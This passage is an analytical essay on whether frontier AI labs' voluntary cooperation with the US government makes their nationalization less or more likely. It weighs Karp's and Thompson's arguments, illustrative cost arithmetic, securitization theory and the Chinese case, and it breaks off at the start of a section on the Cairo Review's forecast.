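# Does AI Labs' Cooperation with Governments Prevent or Hasten Nationalization?

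## What counts as nationalization and what the two views predict

Nationalization ordinarily means the transfer of a private company or industry to state ownership. In the United States, researchers, executives and politicians now argue over whether the government will nationalize the country's frontier labs, the companies that develop the most capable general-purpose AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Meanwhile, the labs have voluntarily moved closer to the government. They sell to the Department of Defense (which the Trump administration calls the Department of War), they let officials test models before release, and their leaders describe advanced AI as a matter of national security. "Accommodation" here means this voluntary cooperation.

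Some people think AI labs' cooperation with governments makes nationalization less likely, because it gives the state what it would otherwise have to seize. Others think cooperation makes nationalization more likely, because it gets everyone used to state control. Both claims are hard to test without first settling what counts as nationalization, because people use the word for quite different things.

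Senator Bernie Sanders has a bill that would give the government 50% of AI companies, according to Fortune (2026). Schneier on Security's *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them* (2026) has a different motive, unrelated to national security. It proposes that the state turn the two labs into national laboratories under democratic control if investors abandon them. Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, list three ways the US could come to run a national AI project: nationalizing existing developers, starting its own project, or forming a public-private partnership. Only the first is nationalization in the ordinary sense, though they also ask how a partnership might later turn into it.

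And there may be a route that transfers nothing. The Defense Production Act (DPA), a law of 1950, lets the president direct private production for national defense. Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, notes that the government might use it to claim so much computing power that nobody outside a state project could train a frontier model. The companies would keep their owners and lose their business. (She adds that the feasibility of this is contested, especially without approval from Congress or the courts.)

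### Five steps from customer to owner

What separates these cases is how much the state gets to decide. Sorting by that gives five steps.

1. The state as customer. It buys a lab's products on negotiated terms, as it has long bought software from the data-analysis company Palantir. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI have all signed Pentagon contracts, according to Gioino (2026), in *Palantir CEO’s rant about the Anthropic-Pentagon feud threatening his company*. Those contracts restricted some uses, and the Pentagon has been negotiating to replace the restrictions with permission for "all lawful purposes".

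2. The state as inspector. Officials see models, test results or facilities, but cannot stop a release on the strength of what they see. Outside AI, the familiar figure is the resident inspector whom the Nuclear Regulatory Commission posts at a power plant (the commission itself has much stronger powers). The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a Commerce Department body, tests frontier models by voluntary agreement. An executive order of June 2026 added a voluntary 30-day channel for access before release and rejected licensing, according to The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?*.

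3. The state as holder of a veto. The lab decides what to build, but needs permission to release it, or has to withdraw it on command. Drug companies live with this under the Food and Drug Administration. For AI the nearest instrument is export control, one of the levers that *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) covers in its treatment of frontier AI as a national strategic asset. In June 2026 the US government restricted access to one of Anthropic's models, Claude Fable 5, for a time.

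4. The state as director. It tells the company what to make, for whom, or on what terms. The War Industries Board did this to American manufacturers in the First World War, and the DPA is the modern means. In February 2026 the Pentagon threatened to use the Act to force changes in Anthropic's terms of service, a threat that set off new debate about state influence over the labs, writes jhallard, in *Can You Nationalize a Frontier AI Lab?*. How the Act would have applied is still unclear.

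5. The state as owner. The Tennessee Valley Authority, the public power company, is the standard American case. Kim, in *Why we need a TVA for AI*, recalls that Congress first turned down a bid by Henry Ford for the government's factories and dam in the valley. More recently the Trump administration took a stake in the chipmaker Intel. As of June 2026 the frontier labs themselves remained in private hands.

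The first four steps rank control fairly well. Ownership fits the ranking only loosely, because shares don't always carry a say in decisions. In one proposal Kim mentions, publicly held nonvoting shares would pass some of the labs' profits to citizens but give the state no say, even if it held half of a lab. In another, golden shares would let the government block a company's choices when public safety is at stake, even if it owned almost none of the company. Running a laboratory is also separate from owning it. According to the acknowledgements of *AI Sovereignty* (2026), a subsidiary of Honeywell manages and operates Sandia National Laboratories for the Department of Energy.

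A government does not have to take these steps in order. It can buy from a lab, inspect it and hold a veto over it in the same month. The Cairo Review does forecast an order for the United States, in which the government first gains visibility into the labs, then grants conditional permission for training and release, then integrates the labs with classified and military work, and takes them over only if those steps fail or a crisis comes. This forecast is about how officials will behave, and a sudden enough shock could make it wrong.

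### Soft nationalization

The expectation that the state will gain control without taking ownership predates most of these events. In August 2024, Deric Cheng and Corin Katzke's essay *Soft Nationalization* (Cheng 2024) described a process in which the US government gradually increases its control over frontier labs, one measure at a time, as national security concerns grow, without taking full ownership. They were arguing against former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner's prediction that the government would gather all frontier work into a single "Manhattan Project for AI".

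Cheng and Katzke list thirteen sets of levers under four headings:

- Management and governance. The mild end is monitoring and early access to models. Further along come permanent government liaisons inside the lab, seats on the board, and a say in who runs the company.
- Operational control. The state can limit what a lab develops, whom it serves, what customers use the model for and how much computing power it gets. Each limit has a gentle form and a drastic one: a duty to report large training runs at one end, a ban on them at the other.
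- Security and containment. These levers include clearances for staff, classification of research, audits of cybersecurity, and a switch by which a federal agency could turn a system off.
- Finance. The state can buy a minority stake, a golden share, a majority or the whole company, or it can cap profits and tax the labs specially.

Several of these are ordinary regulation. Banks, power plants and drug companies undergo inspections and audits, and few people would say the state has nationalized them, even softly. Readers raised this in 2024, and a reply on the essay's behalf conceded that the term fits monitoring and oversight badly. Soft nationalization is better defined more narrowly, as growing state control over what a lab builds, releases or sells while the lab stays privately owned. This definition covers the veto and director steps on the scale. Contracts and testing matter to the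 argument because they could lead to those steps.

They thought a single government-run project was unlikely, partly because of its size. They counted more than $1 trillion of private funding and tens of thousands of participants in the industry. Several of the labs sit inside companies worth over $1 trillion each, whose long-term plans depend on the models, and the project might also need Nvidia, then worth about $3 trillion. A takeover on that scale would meet enormous legal and political resistance. They also expected officials to fear that it would slow American research by removing competition, and noted that the United States had preferred private provision for decades. Most important here, they thought the government could probably get what it wanted by easier means.

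The weaker part of this case is that nationalization would be expensive and legally difficult. Those obstacles hold as long as officials treat AI like other industries. A government that came to believe superintelligence was close, and that whoever controlled it would dominate everyone else, might find the money and legal authority rather quickly. The stronger part is that a state can control AI without owning it. Security officials probably want specific things (assured military use, secure model weights, no access for China), and a state can get all of them while leaving the company with its shareholders and the chatbot available to civilians. The paper's illustrative scenarios reflect this distinction. The only full acquisition is of a biotech startup in 2035, after its software makes bioweapons easy to design. In the scenario of an arms race with China, the labs get government board members,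 security clearances and compulsory military work, but keep their owners.

*The End of the Foundation Model Era* (2026) draws a similar distinction from the history of nuclear technology, arguing that the state wants to control strategic applications and does not need to own the physics. The comparison is limited because the US government developed nuclear technology itself from the start and never had to take it from a private industry.

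### What each view predicts

The forestalling view is that accommodation makes nationalization less likely. A state that can already use the best models and gets early access to the next ones gains little from taking over a lab, but a lab's refusal to cooperate gives it a reason to do so. Gioino reported that Alex Karp, the chief executive of Palantir, made this argument bluntly in March 2026, saying that companies that eliminate white-collar jobs and also refuse to support the military should expect nationalization.

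The hastening view is that accommodation makes nationalization, formal or soft, more likely or brings it sooner. Contracts and tests give officials a foothold in the labs and something to lose. Talk of AI as a weapon also makes exceptional powers look reasonable, a process political scientists call securitization. The Cairo Review offers a version of this argument, that lab leaders who call their product strategically decisive are making the case for state authority over releases, access and eventually the labs' governance.

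If the forestalling view is right, one should find that:

- new controls fall on labs that refuse the state and spare labs that cooperate, where their models are about equally capable;
- controls on a lab loosen once it comes to terms;
- voluntary arrangements stay voluntary, since officials who get what they ask for have no need to give orders;
- politicians who want public ownership cite the labs' refusals, and lose support when the labs cooperate.

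If the hastening view is right, one should find that:

- controls spread to cooperative labs too;
- they arrive through channels that cooperation opened, as when a testing agreement turns into a condition of release or a contract becomes the means of dictating terms;
- officials justify their new powers with the labs' own warnings;
- alternatives lose ground, so that civilian regulators and international bodies give up money, staff or authority to security agencies.

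Both views can explain why a state would punish a lab for refusing its demands, though such punishment seems at first to favor the forestalling view. The obvious example is Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon in 2026. Anthropic had put its Claude models into classified systems before the dispute. The Pentagon penalized it with a supply chain risk designation, which lets the Pentagon exclude a supplier's products from its own systems and from its contractors' work for it. This hurts a supplier most when the Pentagon already uses its products. A believer in the hastening view can argue that cooperation created the dependence, and that the dependence made refusal intolerable. A lab that had never sold to the military would be a better test, but the four labs on Gioino's list had all signed contracts.

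If the labs stay privately owned, that would also be weak evidence that cooperation prevents nationalization, because Cheng and Katzke expected private ownership to survive for reasons of size, law and convenience.

### Capability as a common cause

The main difficulty is that AI has been getting much more capable throughout. As models become useful for hacking, the military wants to buy them, labs want help securing them, and officials want a say over who gets them. Cooperation and control would then rise together even if neither affected the other. Barnett and Scher expected governments to become more involved as AI gained military and economic importance, and that expectation doesn't depend on how cooperative the labs are.

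Anthropic's Mythos model is an example. The company judged the model's hacking abilities too dangerous for general release, gave access to selected organizations, and offered to help the government defend against the risk. The Cairo Review treats this as conceding the premise of state control, that some capabilities are too consequential for an ordinary product launch. That may be right, but officials who learned about Mythos's abilities from another source might well have reached the same conclusion.

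By late 2026 some of the labs were themselves asking for government control. On 30 November Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, suggested that the government have authority to block training runs and releases, according to Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026), a repost of an Axios story. No such law existed yet, but if Congress passed one, the government would gain a veto over cooperative labs at the request of one of them. That would seem to support the hastening view, though cooperation may not explain the request. Amodei's stated reason was that only a legal mandate could ensure that every company complied, and a lab with no government contracts could have had the same reason.

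The threat of nationalization can also cause cooperation. If executives take Karp's warning seriously, they will cooperate most when they think a takeover is near. Cooperation would then tend to precede takeovers even if it didn't cause them, which would make it look more harmful than it is. Cooperation can also look more protective than it is, if a cooperative lab escapes controls only because its models are weaker.

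Comparing labs with similar models in the same months removes part of the problem. Tracing a particular control back to its origin also helps, by showing who first raised concerns, which legal power officials used, and whether they would have had the information or leverage without the lab's earlier help. The Cairo Review's four triggers for a harder US line suggest what to look for. A sudden Chinese advance, or a model that crosses a dangerous threshold, could alarm Washington however the labs had behaved. Cooperation lowers the risk of the third trigger, a loss of visibility, such as when officials discover a major training run too late. It raises the risk of the fourth, military dependence on frontier models, because cooperation creates that dependence.

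The two views can also both be true if the forestalling view is about ownership and the hastening view is about control. A state that can veto a lab's releases and direct part of its work has less reason to buy the lab, so cooperation might protect shareholders by helping officials acquire those powers. The views conflict only over soft nationalization, where they disagree about whether cooperating leaves a lab freer to decide what it builds and releases than keeping its distance would.

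## The argument that cooperation removes the reason for a takeover

### Karp, Altman and Thompson

The best-known statement of the view that cooperation prevents nationalization came from Alex Karp in early March 2026, at a Washington conference run by the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz. The United States and Israel had attacked Iran that weekend, and the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic was widely covered in the press. Karp warned that AI companies would be nationalized if they both eliminated white-collar jobs and refused to support the military.

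Karp's reasoning was more about voters than the military. He argued that AI threatens the jobs of educated professionals, who mostly vote Democratic, and that a lab that refuses to work with the Pentagon offends people who admire soldiers, many of them Republicans. Each party would therefore have a different reason to dislike the labs. Gioino reported that Karp called this a "horseshoe effect", meaning that left and right would agree on taking over the industry and on nothing else. In the transcript of The a16z Show's *Palantir CEO Alex Karp on the Zero-Sum AI Race* (2026), Karp also predicted that politicians would find that nationalization was "the one winning issue".

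He said he wasn't asking for complete obedience. He compared the labs to the Hollywood studios, which set up a film rating system because they expected Washington to impose a worse one. The labs could likewise agree among themselves on what to do about displaced workers, and on a presumption that soldiers get whatever best protects them. He granted that people in both parties care about surveillance and privacy, and he thought the two sides could nearly agree if they cleared up cultural misunderstandings.

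Karp had a commercial interest in such an agreement, though that doesn't make the warning wrong. Palantir's main AI product connects frontier models, including Claude, to military and intelligence work, and Gioino noted that losing Claude would force the company to rebuild in the middle of its contracts.

A bigger problem is that selling to the military meets only one of Karp's two conditions, since it does nothing for people who lose their jobs. In October, long after the leading labs had signed Pentagon contracts, Ackerman (2026) called for a takeover in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*. He cited the danger to readers' jobs, freedom and lives, and described AI as a weapon of mass destruction in the hands of oligarchs. More military work is unlikely to satisfy him. The right has shown interest too. In June President Trump spoke warmly of a "partnership" with the labs, which Lichtenberg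 (2026), in *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie*, took as openness to partial government ownership. Karp may therefore have been right that left and right would converge on nationalization, but he may have overestimated how much military cooperation could do to prevent it.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, took questions on X that same month while his company was renegotiating its terms with the Pentagon. Semafor's *Sam Altman pledges OpenAI deference to government amid Anthropic rift* (2026) summarized him as saying that an elected government should outrank private companies, and that he was terrified of AI companies that acted as if they had more power than the government. He also called the government's treatment of Anthropic "an extremely scary precedent". Altman said in March that it might have been better for a government project to build AGI (artificial general intelligence,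 roughly AI that can do most of the intellectual work people do), that nationalization looked unlikely on the current path, and that close partnership between governments and labs mattered a great deal.

Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, was justifying cooperation with the government, and his remarks are not much evidence that cooperation prevents nationalization. He didn't say that it does, and someone who thinks a government project might have been better has no obvious reason to want to prevent one.

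Ben Thompson, who writes the technology newsletter Stratechery, asked much more of labs than Karp did. In a passage quoted in Gruber (2026), he argued that if AI is on its way to being as powerful as nuclear weapons, a lab that keeps the final say over its use is building a power base to rival the US military. Either the lab accepts a subordinate position and leaves those decisions to Congress and the president, or the government moves against it. A lab could sell to the Pentagon for years under negotiated limits and still not satisfy Thompson, because he objects to the limits themselves.

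### What a takeover would cost

Cooperation can protect a lab only if the government would prefer a willing supplier to one it has taken over. The fullest argument for that preference is an essay by jhallard, who worked for a few years on the technical side of a frontier lab.

In the essay, jhallard estimates that a model the Pentagon obtained today would fall behind the best commercial ones within three months, so a lab's value lies in its ability to make the next model. Much of that ability is tacit knowledge, which people use but haven't written down. Researchers choose training settings partly by instinct, experiments work for reasons nobody can explain, and it can take intricate investigation to understand why a training run was disappointing. The government could seize the chips and the files, but it couldn't make anyone work 80-hour weeks. Researchers can leave for a rival because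 California doesn't enforce non-compete agreements, and a surprising number of the most important ones are already rich.

jhallard then imagines how coercion would play out. (The events are invented, and the essay leaves the law to others, assuming that a determined government will find a way.) The Pentagon compels Anthropic to retrain Claude so that it stops refusing military requests. The work takes twice as long as it should. Three or four senior people leave within a month or so, and reorganizing their teams slows down everyone else. Investors start to worry that the state will take the company's assets, the valuation falls, and the company struggles to pay for computing power it has already ordered. The government rescues it in exchange for board seats, and ends up in control of a lab that has dropped behind its competitors.

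The part of the argument about investors has now been partly tested, and it did badly. In February 2026, the month of the Pentagon's threats, Anthropic's valuation stood at $380 billion, according to Dubach's *Two Anthropics*. By November the Pentagon had designated the company a supply chain risk, and the government had temporarily restricted one of its models. Anthropic nonetheless went public at a valuation of about $1.5 trillion, or $1.1 trillion excluding stock options and similar claims, according to Khaleej Times' *Anthropic raises record $81 billion in IPO at $1.5 trillion valuation* (2026). Its revenue for the first half of the year was up 1,300%, and it made an adjusted operating profit of $1.6 billion, according to WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026). jhallard had described the labs as far from profitable.

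Political risk may still have lowered Anthropic's valuation. Investors paid about 18.5 times its annualized revenue, which was $81 billion at the end of October, while jhallard gave 25 times as the going rate for a frontier lab. Fear of an AI bubble would explain the lower multiple just as well. The test also covers only threats and partial measures, since nobody tried to replace Anthropic's management or take its assets. It is still evidence against the idea that a public fight with the government is enough to leave a lab short of money, which is how the trouble starts in jhallard's scenario.

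The claim about staff is harder to check. jhallard's main evidence is Meta, which hired top researchers with pay packages in the tens of millions of dollars and, when the essay appeared, still hadn't caught up with the leaders. That shows that brilliant individuals don't automatically make a good team. A takeover is a different case, because the team would start out intact, with the same managers and the same computers. Google bought DeepMind in 2014 and DeepMind stayed at the frontier, so a change of owner doesn't have to break a lab. (But DeepMind agreed to that sale, and nobody bought it to make weapons.)

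How many people left would probably depend on what the government wanted the lab for. A researcher who would quit over autonomous weapons might stay for a project to slow AI down, and by late November some staff at OpenAI and Anthropic wanted to stop training new models, according to Ya Libnan. Employees can also more easily afford to leave once they are able to sell their shares, and The Paypers' *Anthropic raises USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO* predicted that Anthropic's listing would make thousands of current and former employees paper millionaires. Where they went would matter too, since a researcher who moved from a nationalized Anthropic to OpenAI would be lost to the government's project but would still work for an American company that sells to the Pentagon.

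The most serious objection to the staff argument comes from jhallard's own essay, which credits it to Herbie Bradley. Every frontier lab is trying to automate its research. A lab that depends on 200 irreplaceable researchers stops functioning under government pressure. If 15 executives oversee mostly automated research, the lab looks more like an ordinary defense contractor, and governments have decades of practice in pressuring those. So the government might wait until research is automated. jhallard calls this "nationalization by patience" and thinks it is perhaps the most likely outcome in the long run. If that's right, staff protect labs less as the labs' models improve.

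The Takings Clause of the Fifth Amendment requires the government to pay "just compensation" for private property that it takes, as The Volokh Conspiracy (2026) pointed out in a discussion of Senator Sanders's plan. Anthropic's market value at the close of its first day of trading was about $1.3 trillion, or $1.8 trillion including options and similar claims. The government would get a valuable company in return, so it would lose less than it paid, mainly the value lost as staff and customers left. But Congress would still have to find the money. This expense protects a lab only while its share price stays high. Schneier on Security proposes a takeover only after investors have fled, and good relations with the Pentagon wouldn't do much to keep them.

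A president who acted without Congress would face a precedent from 1952, when Harry Truman seized the country's steel mills by executive order. The steel companies sued, and the Supreme Court ruled against him in what Lawfare's *The Legal Bases for Government Stakes in Private Firms* calls the seminal case on executive power. The Defense Production Act (DPA) offers another route, but presidents have barely used its power to allocate private production since the Korean War, according to the legal research group LawAI.

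Compensation is mostly a problem for a government that wants to own a lab. *TakeTok*, a legal article about the US ban on TikTok, finds little case law on whether the government owes anything when it bans a product or forces its sale. The AI company xAI argued that a California disclosure law took its trade secrets without compensation. In March 2026 a federal court declined to block the law because xAI hadn't shown that the disclosures threatened any secrets, and Lawfare reports that the company has appealed. So a trillion-dollar bill might deter the government from buying a lab without stopping it from vetoing a release. The risk of losing staff, however, should make officials hesitate over orders as well as seizures. In jhallard's scenario, the researchers start leaving over the forced retraining, while the shareholders still own everything.

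### A contract compared with a takeover

Some arithmetic makes the forestalling view more precise. The numbers are this reference's own illustration, and they don't estimate anything real.

Let V be the value to the state of full access to a lab's work. A contract gives the state a share a of that value at a price p, so it is worth aV − p. A takeover gives the state all of that value except a share d, which is lost when staff leave, but compensation, litigation and political trouble reduce the takeover's worth by K. It is therefore worth (1 − d)V − K.

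Suppose V = 100, a = 0.6, p = 5, d = 0.3 and K = 30. The contract is worth 60 − 5 = 55 and the takeover is worth 70 − 30 = 40, so the state signs the contract.

If the lab refuses, the state gets only what it can obtain without a deal, say a = 0.2 at p = 0, which is worth 20. The takeover is still worth 40, so it is now the better choice, which is the outcome Karp warns about. But if a rival lab will sell at a = 0.5 and p = 5, buying from the rival is worth 45, and the state has no reason to seize the lab that refused.

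| Situation | Value without a takeover | Value of a takeover | Takeover is better once V exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| The lab sells | 55 | 40 | 250 |
| The lab refuses, no rival sells | 20 | 40 | 60 |
| The lab refuses, a rival sells | 45 | 40 | 125 |

The case with a rival resembles what happened in 2026, when the government signed a deal with OpenAI for classified work after threatening Anthropic. It has the odd implication that one lab's cooperation can protect another lab from a takeover, even if the other lab has refused to cooperate. But it doesn't protect the other lab from lesser punishments, which probably become more tempting once the Pentagon has a replacement supplier.

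The last column of the table comes from setting the two values equal, which gives V = (K − p) / (1 − d − a). For the lab that sells, this is 25 / 0.1 = 250. There is a limit because a takeover delivers slightly more access than the contract (70% against 60%), and the value of that extra access grows with V while K stays fixed. Cooperating raises the limit from 60 to 250, about two doublings. If the value of frontier AI to the state doubled every year, cooperation would delay a takeover by roughly two years rather than prevent it, though the delay could be worth having.

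The takeover also becomes the better choice if V stays at 100 but d drops below 0.15 or K drops below 15. Automated research would lower d, and a war or a frightening accident could lower K, no matter how cooperative the lab had been.

The lab can respond by offering more. For the state to keep preferring the contract, a has to exceed 0.7 − 25/V, which is 0.45 when V is 100, 0.6 when V is 250, and 0.675 when V is 1,000. It never has to exceed 0.7, though that limit would rise to 0.9 if automation cut d to 0.1. So the claim that cooperation only delays a takeover holds for a lab whose offer stays the same. A lab that keeps improving its offer could stay private indefinitely, but only by handing over nearly everything the state could get by owning it. Thompson reaches roughly the same conclusion without the arithmetic, arguing that the more powerful the technology is, the more a lab has to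 concede.

The comparison treats the government as a single decision-maker calculating which option is better, but Karp's point was that politicians would nationalize the labs because voters wanted it. It also assumes that a contract and a takeover deliver the same kind of thing. A contract might give the army excellent service and still do nothing about a model that officials don't want the public to have.

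### Chinese companies under state direction

China looks like a case where a state gets what it wants from AI companies and therefore leaves them in private hands. The Cairo Review calls the arrangement "state steering". Companies have to file and register their models, pass cybersecurity reviews and follow data rules. The state is also an important customer, and it allocates computing power, arranges partnerships with state-owned enterprises and issues administrative guidance. With these tools, Beijing has little need to take over a company, and doing so might drive away the engineers and entrepreneurs who made it valuable.

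According to the article, Beijing would probably seize a lab outright only in unusual conditions, such as a crisis over Taiwan or a lab becoming indispensable while resisting guidance. Even then, the article predicts that Beijing would begin with tighter licensing and compulsory access.

This supports part of the forestalling view rather well. Legal obstacles to a takeover are much lower in China, so K is presumably lower too. If Beijing still holds back, compensation and lawsuits can't be what keeps Chinese labs private. More likely, steering the labs already gives Beijing about as much as owning them would after their best people had left, which in the notation above means that a is close to or above 1 − d. This inference is tentative because it rests on one article's reading of Chinese policy, and Beijing may have other reasons for restraint.

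It is much weaker evidence on whether voluntary cooperation protects anyone, because Chinese companies can't realistically refuse, so there is no defiant Chinese lab to compare them with. The Cairo Review finds no evidence that Chinese labs have been deeply involved in the country's military industry, unlike Anthropic and OpenAI in the United States. So these companies have stayed private without the military work that Karp considers essential, but they have given up the freedom to disregard the state's instructions, a concession closer to what Thompson demands.

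### Control under another name

One objection is that a lab gains little by avoiding nationalization if it has to behave as though the state already owned it. Gizmodo's *Palantir CEO Uses Slur* raised this objection to Karp's advice. It also treated the Pentagon's threat to use the DPA as a threat of nationalization, because Anthropic would have lost control of its own technology. Palmer Luckey, who heads the weapons maker Anduril, sided with the Pentagon but also saw control as the issue. He argued that innocent-looking contract terms, such as a ban on targeting civilians, can give a supplier enormous power over morally contested decisions.

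The objection is right about a lab that concedes everything, but less convincing about ordinary contracts. A lab that sells to the Pentagon on negotiated terms can still choose its own research, serve civilian customers, and decline to renew. Anthropic refused the Pentagon's terms, which a nationalized lab couldn't have done. The refusal hurt the company, but nine months later it was selling shares on the Nasdaq.

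The objection exposes a gap in the arithmetic, which left out the state's option of giving orders to a lab it doesn't own. If an order would deliver 75% of V at a cost of 15, it would be worth 60, more than either the contract (55) or the takeover (40). A state with no interest in buying the lab might therefore still command it. Cooperation still helps, since the state gains only 5 by giving orders to a cooperative lab and 40 by giving them to one that refuses. But a lab would be taking a risk by relying on that gain staying at 5, because small changes could increase it. The forestalling view is therefore stronger for formal nationalization than for soft nationalization.

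Some labs also want certain kinds of state control. Amodei's proposals of 30 November included independent audits, evaluators stationed inside the labs, and a wait of 60 to 90 days before a lab could use a new model to develop the next one. These would restrict Anthropic's research more than a contract to supply the Pentagon does, but they would come from Congress and apply to its competitors too. David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's science and technology council, called the plan regulatory capture, since big labs could absorb the costs and startups couldn't. If he's right, this kind of control would protect the big labs' owners.

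All the arithmetic above also assumes that K stays the same whatever the labs do. People who hold the hastening view would deny this, since they think cooperation itself makes a takeover cheaper. In the illustration, cooperation would have to cut K by more than half, from 30 to below 15, before the state did better by seizing a cooperative lab than by paying it.

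## The argument that cooperation makes state control normal

People who think cooperation hastens nationalization expect each contract, security clearance and public warning to make state control a little easier to carry out and justify. Part of their case assumes that a company's choice of words can change what a government feels entitled to do, and political scientists have a theory of how this happens.

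### Securitization

Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde set out securitization theory in a 1998 book. They started from the observation that people sometimes do things by speaking, as when someone makes a promise or names a ship. E-International Relations' *Securitisation Theory* explains that calling something a threat has a similar effect, because it changes how listeners see it and respond to it.

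Securitization starts when a speaker presents an issue as a threat to the existence of something people value. Léonard and Kaunert note that this is only a "securitizing move" until an audience accepts it. Leaders can then call for urgent and exceptional measures, a step that Buzan and Wæver include in their definition of securitization, quoted in Stritzel (2007). Even when the threat is real, someone still has to name it and convince others.

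Each step has a recent example in AI. According to the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the large technology companies, Dario Amodei warned in February 2025 that authoritarian governments might use AI to establish military dominance, and gave this as a reason to accelerate American leadership. That summer the Trump administration declared in the first line of its AI Action Plan that the United States was in a race for global dominance in AI, as quoted in Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*. The administration, an important audience, had evidently accepted the framing. In June 2026 the government took the exceptional measure of restricting access to Claude Fable 5, a model that its developer had judged ready for release.

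These examples don't show that one event caused the next, though. There is no evidence that Amodei's statement shaped the plan, and companies had been describing AI development as a race for years. The plan called for fewer regulations, faster construction of data centers and more AI purchases by the Pentagon, which is not a program for taking control of the labs. The government's stated reason for restricting Fable 5 was a jailbreak, a way of getting around the model's safeguards, not Chinese military power.

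The theory also fits companies less well than it fits politicians. A president who declares an emergency can often act on it himself, but a lab that describes a threat can't authorize the response. Officials decide what the exception will be, and they may choose one the lab never wanted. The hastening view depends on this difference between what the labs ask for and what they get.

Another difficulty, which Floyd notes in *Extraordinary or Ordinary Emergency Measures*, is that the original theory counts securitization as successful only if extraordinary measures follow, so it is hard to know what to say about fairly routine security policies. Most dealings between the labs and the government are routine. The government suspended no laws to sign the Pentagon contracts, and the 30-day channel for early access is voluntary. If state control comes through arrangements like these, it will be because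 people have got used to it rather than because of an emergency. So securitization theory explains only part of the view that cooperation hastens nationalization.

### Language, working channels and precedent

The part that the theory does cover is language. When lab leaders describe their products as decisive for national survival, they may persuade officials and voters that more is at stake than they had thought. They also supply material to people who want a takeover for other reasons. Ackerman opened his October column with Anthropic's own proposal for how many deaths or serious injuries a model would have to risk before regulators blocked its release. He read this as Anthropic giving its models permission to kill up to 50 people. That is uncharitable, but it shows how an opponent can turn a lab's safety threshold into an admission. A few days later Ackerman (2026), in *No Bailouts, Just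 Confiscations*, described the industry as a dangerous enterprise that was embedding itself in the security state. Karp had recommended military work as protection against nationalization, and here it was one of the reasons for nationalizing. (Ackerman is a columnist, of course, and can't seize anything.)

Cooperation also creates working channels between labs and government, a separate mechanism that could operate even if nobody spoke about AI in dramatic terms. The Cairo Review reports that Anthropic has embedded software engineers in the National Security Agency (NSA) to help with cyber operations against China. A former NSA director sits on OpenAI's board. Government testers learn how to evaluate the models, and classified deployments require secure computers, cleared staff and legal agreements. A government that later wanted to direct a lab's work would already have many of the people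 and much of the equipment in place. The secrecy of this work may also matter. *High vs. Low AGI* (2025), which applies securitization theory to advanced AI, argues that the security framing has trouble taking hold while development happens through published research and open-source software. Security agencies, however, can classify information and limit who takes part.

Cooperation may also change who works at a lab. Employees who object to military work have a reason to leave when the contracts begin, so those who remain are probably less likely to walk out if the government takes over. Google banned the use of its AI for weapons after staff protested in 2018 against Project Maven, a Pentagon program. It dropped the ban in February 2025 even though employees were still protesting, according to the AI Now Institute. But closer contact could also make officials more cautious about a takeover.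 An NSA manager who has watched Anthropic's engineers work might conclude that the agency could never run the lab without them.

Voluntary cooperation may be turning into an obligation. The Cairo Review says multiple AI executives reportedly believe that the government now expects early access to advanced models and continuous consultation around major launches. This is the kind of change we would expect if cooperation hastens nationalization, though the evidence is only a report of what some executives think.

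Once a government has used a power, it has less to explain the next time. In 2023 President Biden invoked the Defense Production Act in an executive order to make developers of powerful models share safety-test results. The Cairo Review argues that this normalized the idea of exceptional state access to information about them. President Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office, so a precedent can be undone, but the Pentagon's 2026 threat to use the same law against Anthropic suggests that officials still had the precedent in mind.

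Futurism's *Insiders Afraid the Government Will Nationalize the AI Industry* reported that Kevin Roose, co-host of the technology podcast Hard Fork, worried that the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic was an "early dress rehearsal" for nationalization. His co-host, Casey Newton, was more hopeful and thought an agreement between OpenAI and the government might relieve the pressure on everyone if other labs signed it too. Kalash (2026) argued in *Is the Age of Purely Private-Sector AI Coming to an End?* that nationalization has already begun, because it usually starts with equity stakes, dependence on government purchases and national security vetoes. This conclusion depends heavily on how he defines nationalization, since governments have held stakes in companies and bought from them for decades without taking them over.

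### A cheaper takeover

The arithmetic from the previous section shows how large an effect these mechanisms would need to have. In that example, a contract was worth 55 to the state and a takeover was worth 40. This assumed that full access is worth 100 (V), that a share of 0.3 is lost when staff leave (d), and that compensation, litigation and political trouble reduce the value of a takeover by 30 (K).

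Suppose cooperation cuts K to 10, because the public and the courts are used to state control, and cuts d to 0.15, because the remaining staff are comfortable with government work. The takeover is then worth 85 − 10 = 75, and the state should seize the lab.

| Situation | Value without a takeover | Value of a takeover | Takeover is better once V exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| The lab cooperates, and K and d stay the same | 55 | 40 | 250 |
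| The lab cooperates, and K and d fall | 55 | 75 | 20 |
| The lab keeps its distance, and no rival sells | 20 | 40 | 60 |

If K and d fall, a cooperative lab is in at least as much danger of being seized as one that keeps its distance. When V is 100, the state gains 20 by seizing either lab. When V is between 20 and 60, the state seizes only the cooperative lab, which would have avoided a takeover by keeping its distance.

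The costs don't have to fall this far for a takeover to beat the contract. With V at 100, K + 100d has to be less than 45. It started at 60, so cooperation only has to remove a little over a quarter of it. Language that only raised V would have to lift it from 100 to above 250, because a more valuable technology also makes the contract more valuable. If the labs' language brings a takeover closer, it probably does so mainly by making one easier to defend, which lowers K.

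These numbers are flawed because K includes the compensation the government would owe shareholders. Cooperation doesn't reduce that compensation, and government contracts probably increase it by raising the share price. If compensation accounts for 20 of the original 30, K can't fall below 20. The takeover is then worth 65 if d falls to 0.15. If d stays at 0.3, it is worth only 50, and the state prefers the contract again. The case for a full takeover therefore depends heavily on the staff becoming more willing to stay.

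Orders to a privately owned lab mostly avoid the compensation problem. In the earlier illustration, an order gave the state a benefit of 75 at a cost of 15, which left it 5 better off than the contract did. If staff with security clearances and established precedents cut the cost to 5, that advantage grows to 15. The hastening view is therefore easier to defend for soft nationalization than for a change of ownership.

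### The Cairo Review's stages and triggers

The Cairo Review's article of June 2026 also expects control to come without ownership. Each of the three stages it forecasts has its own tools:

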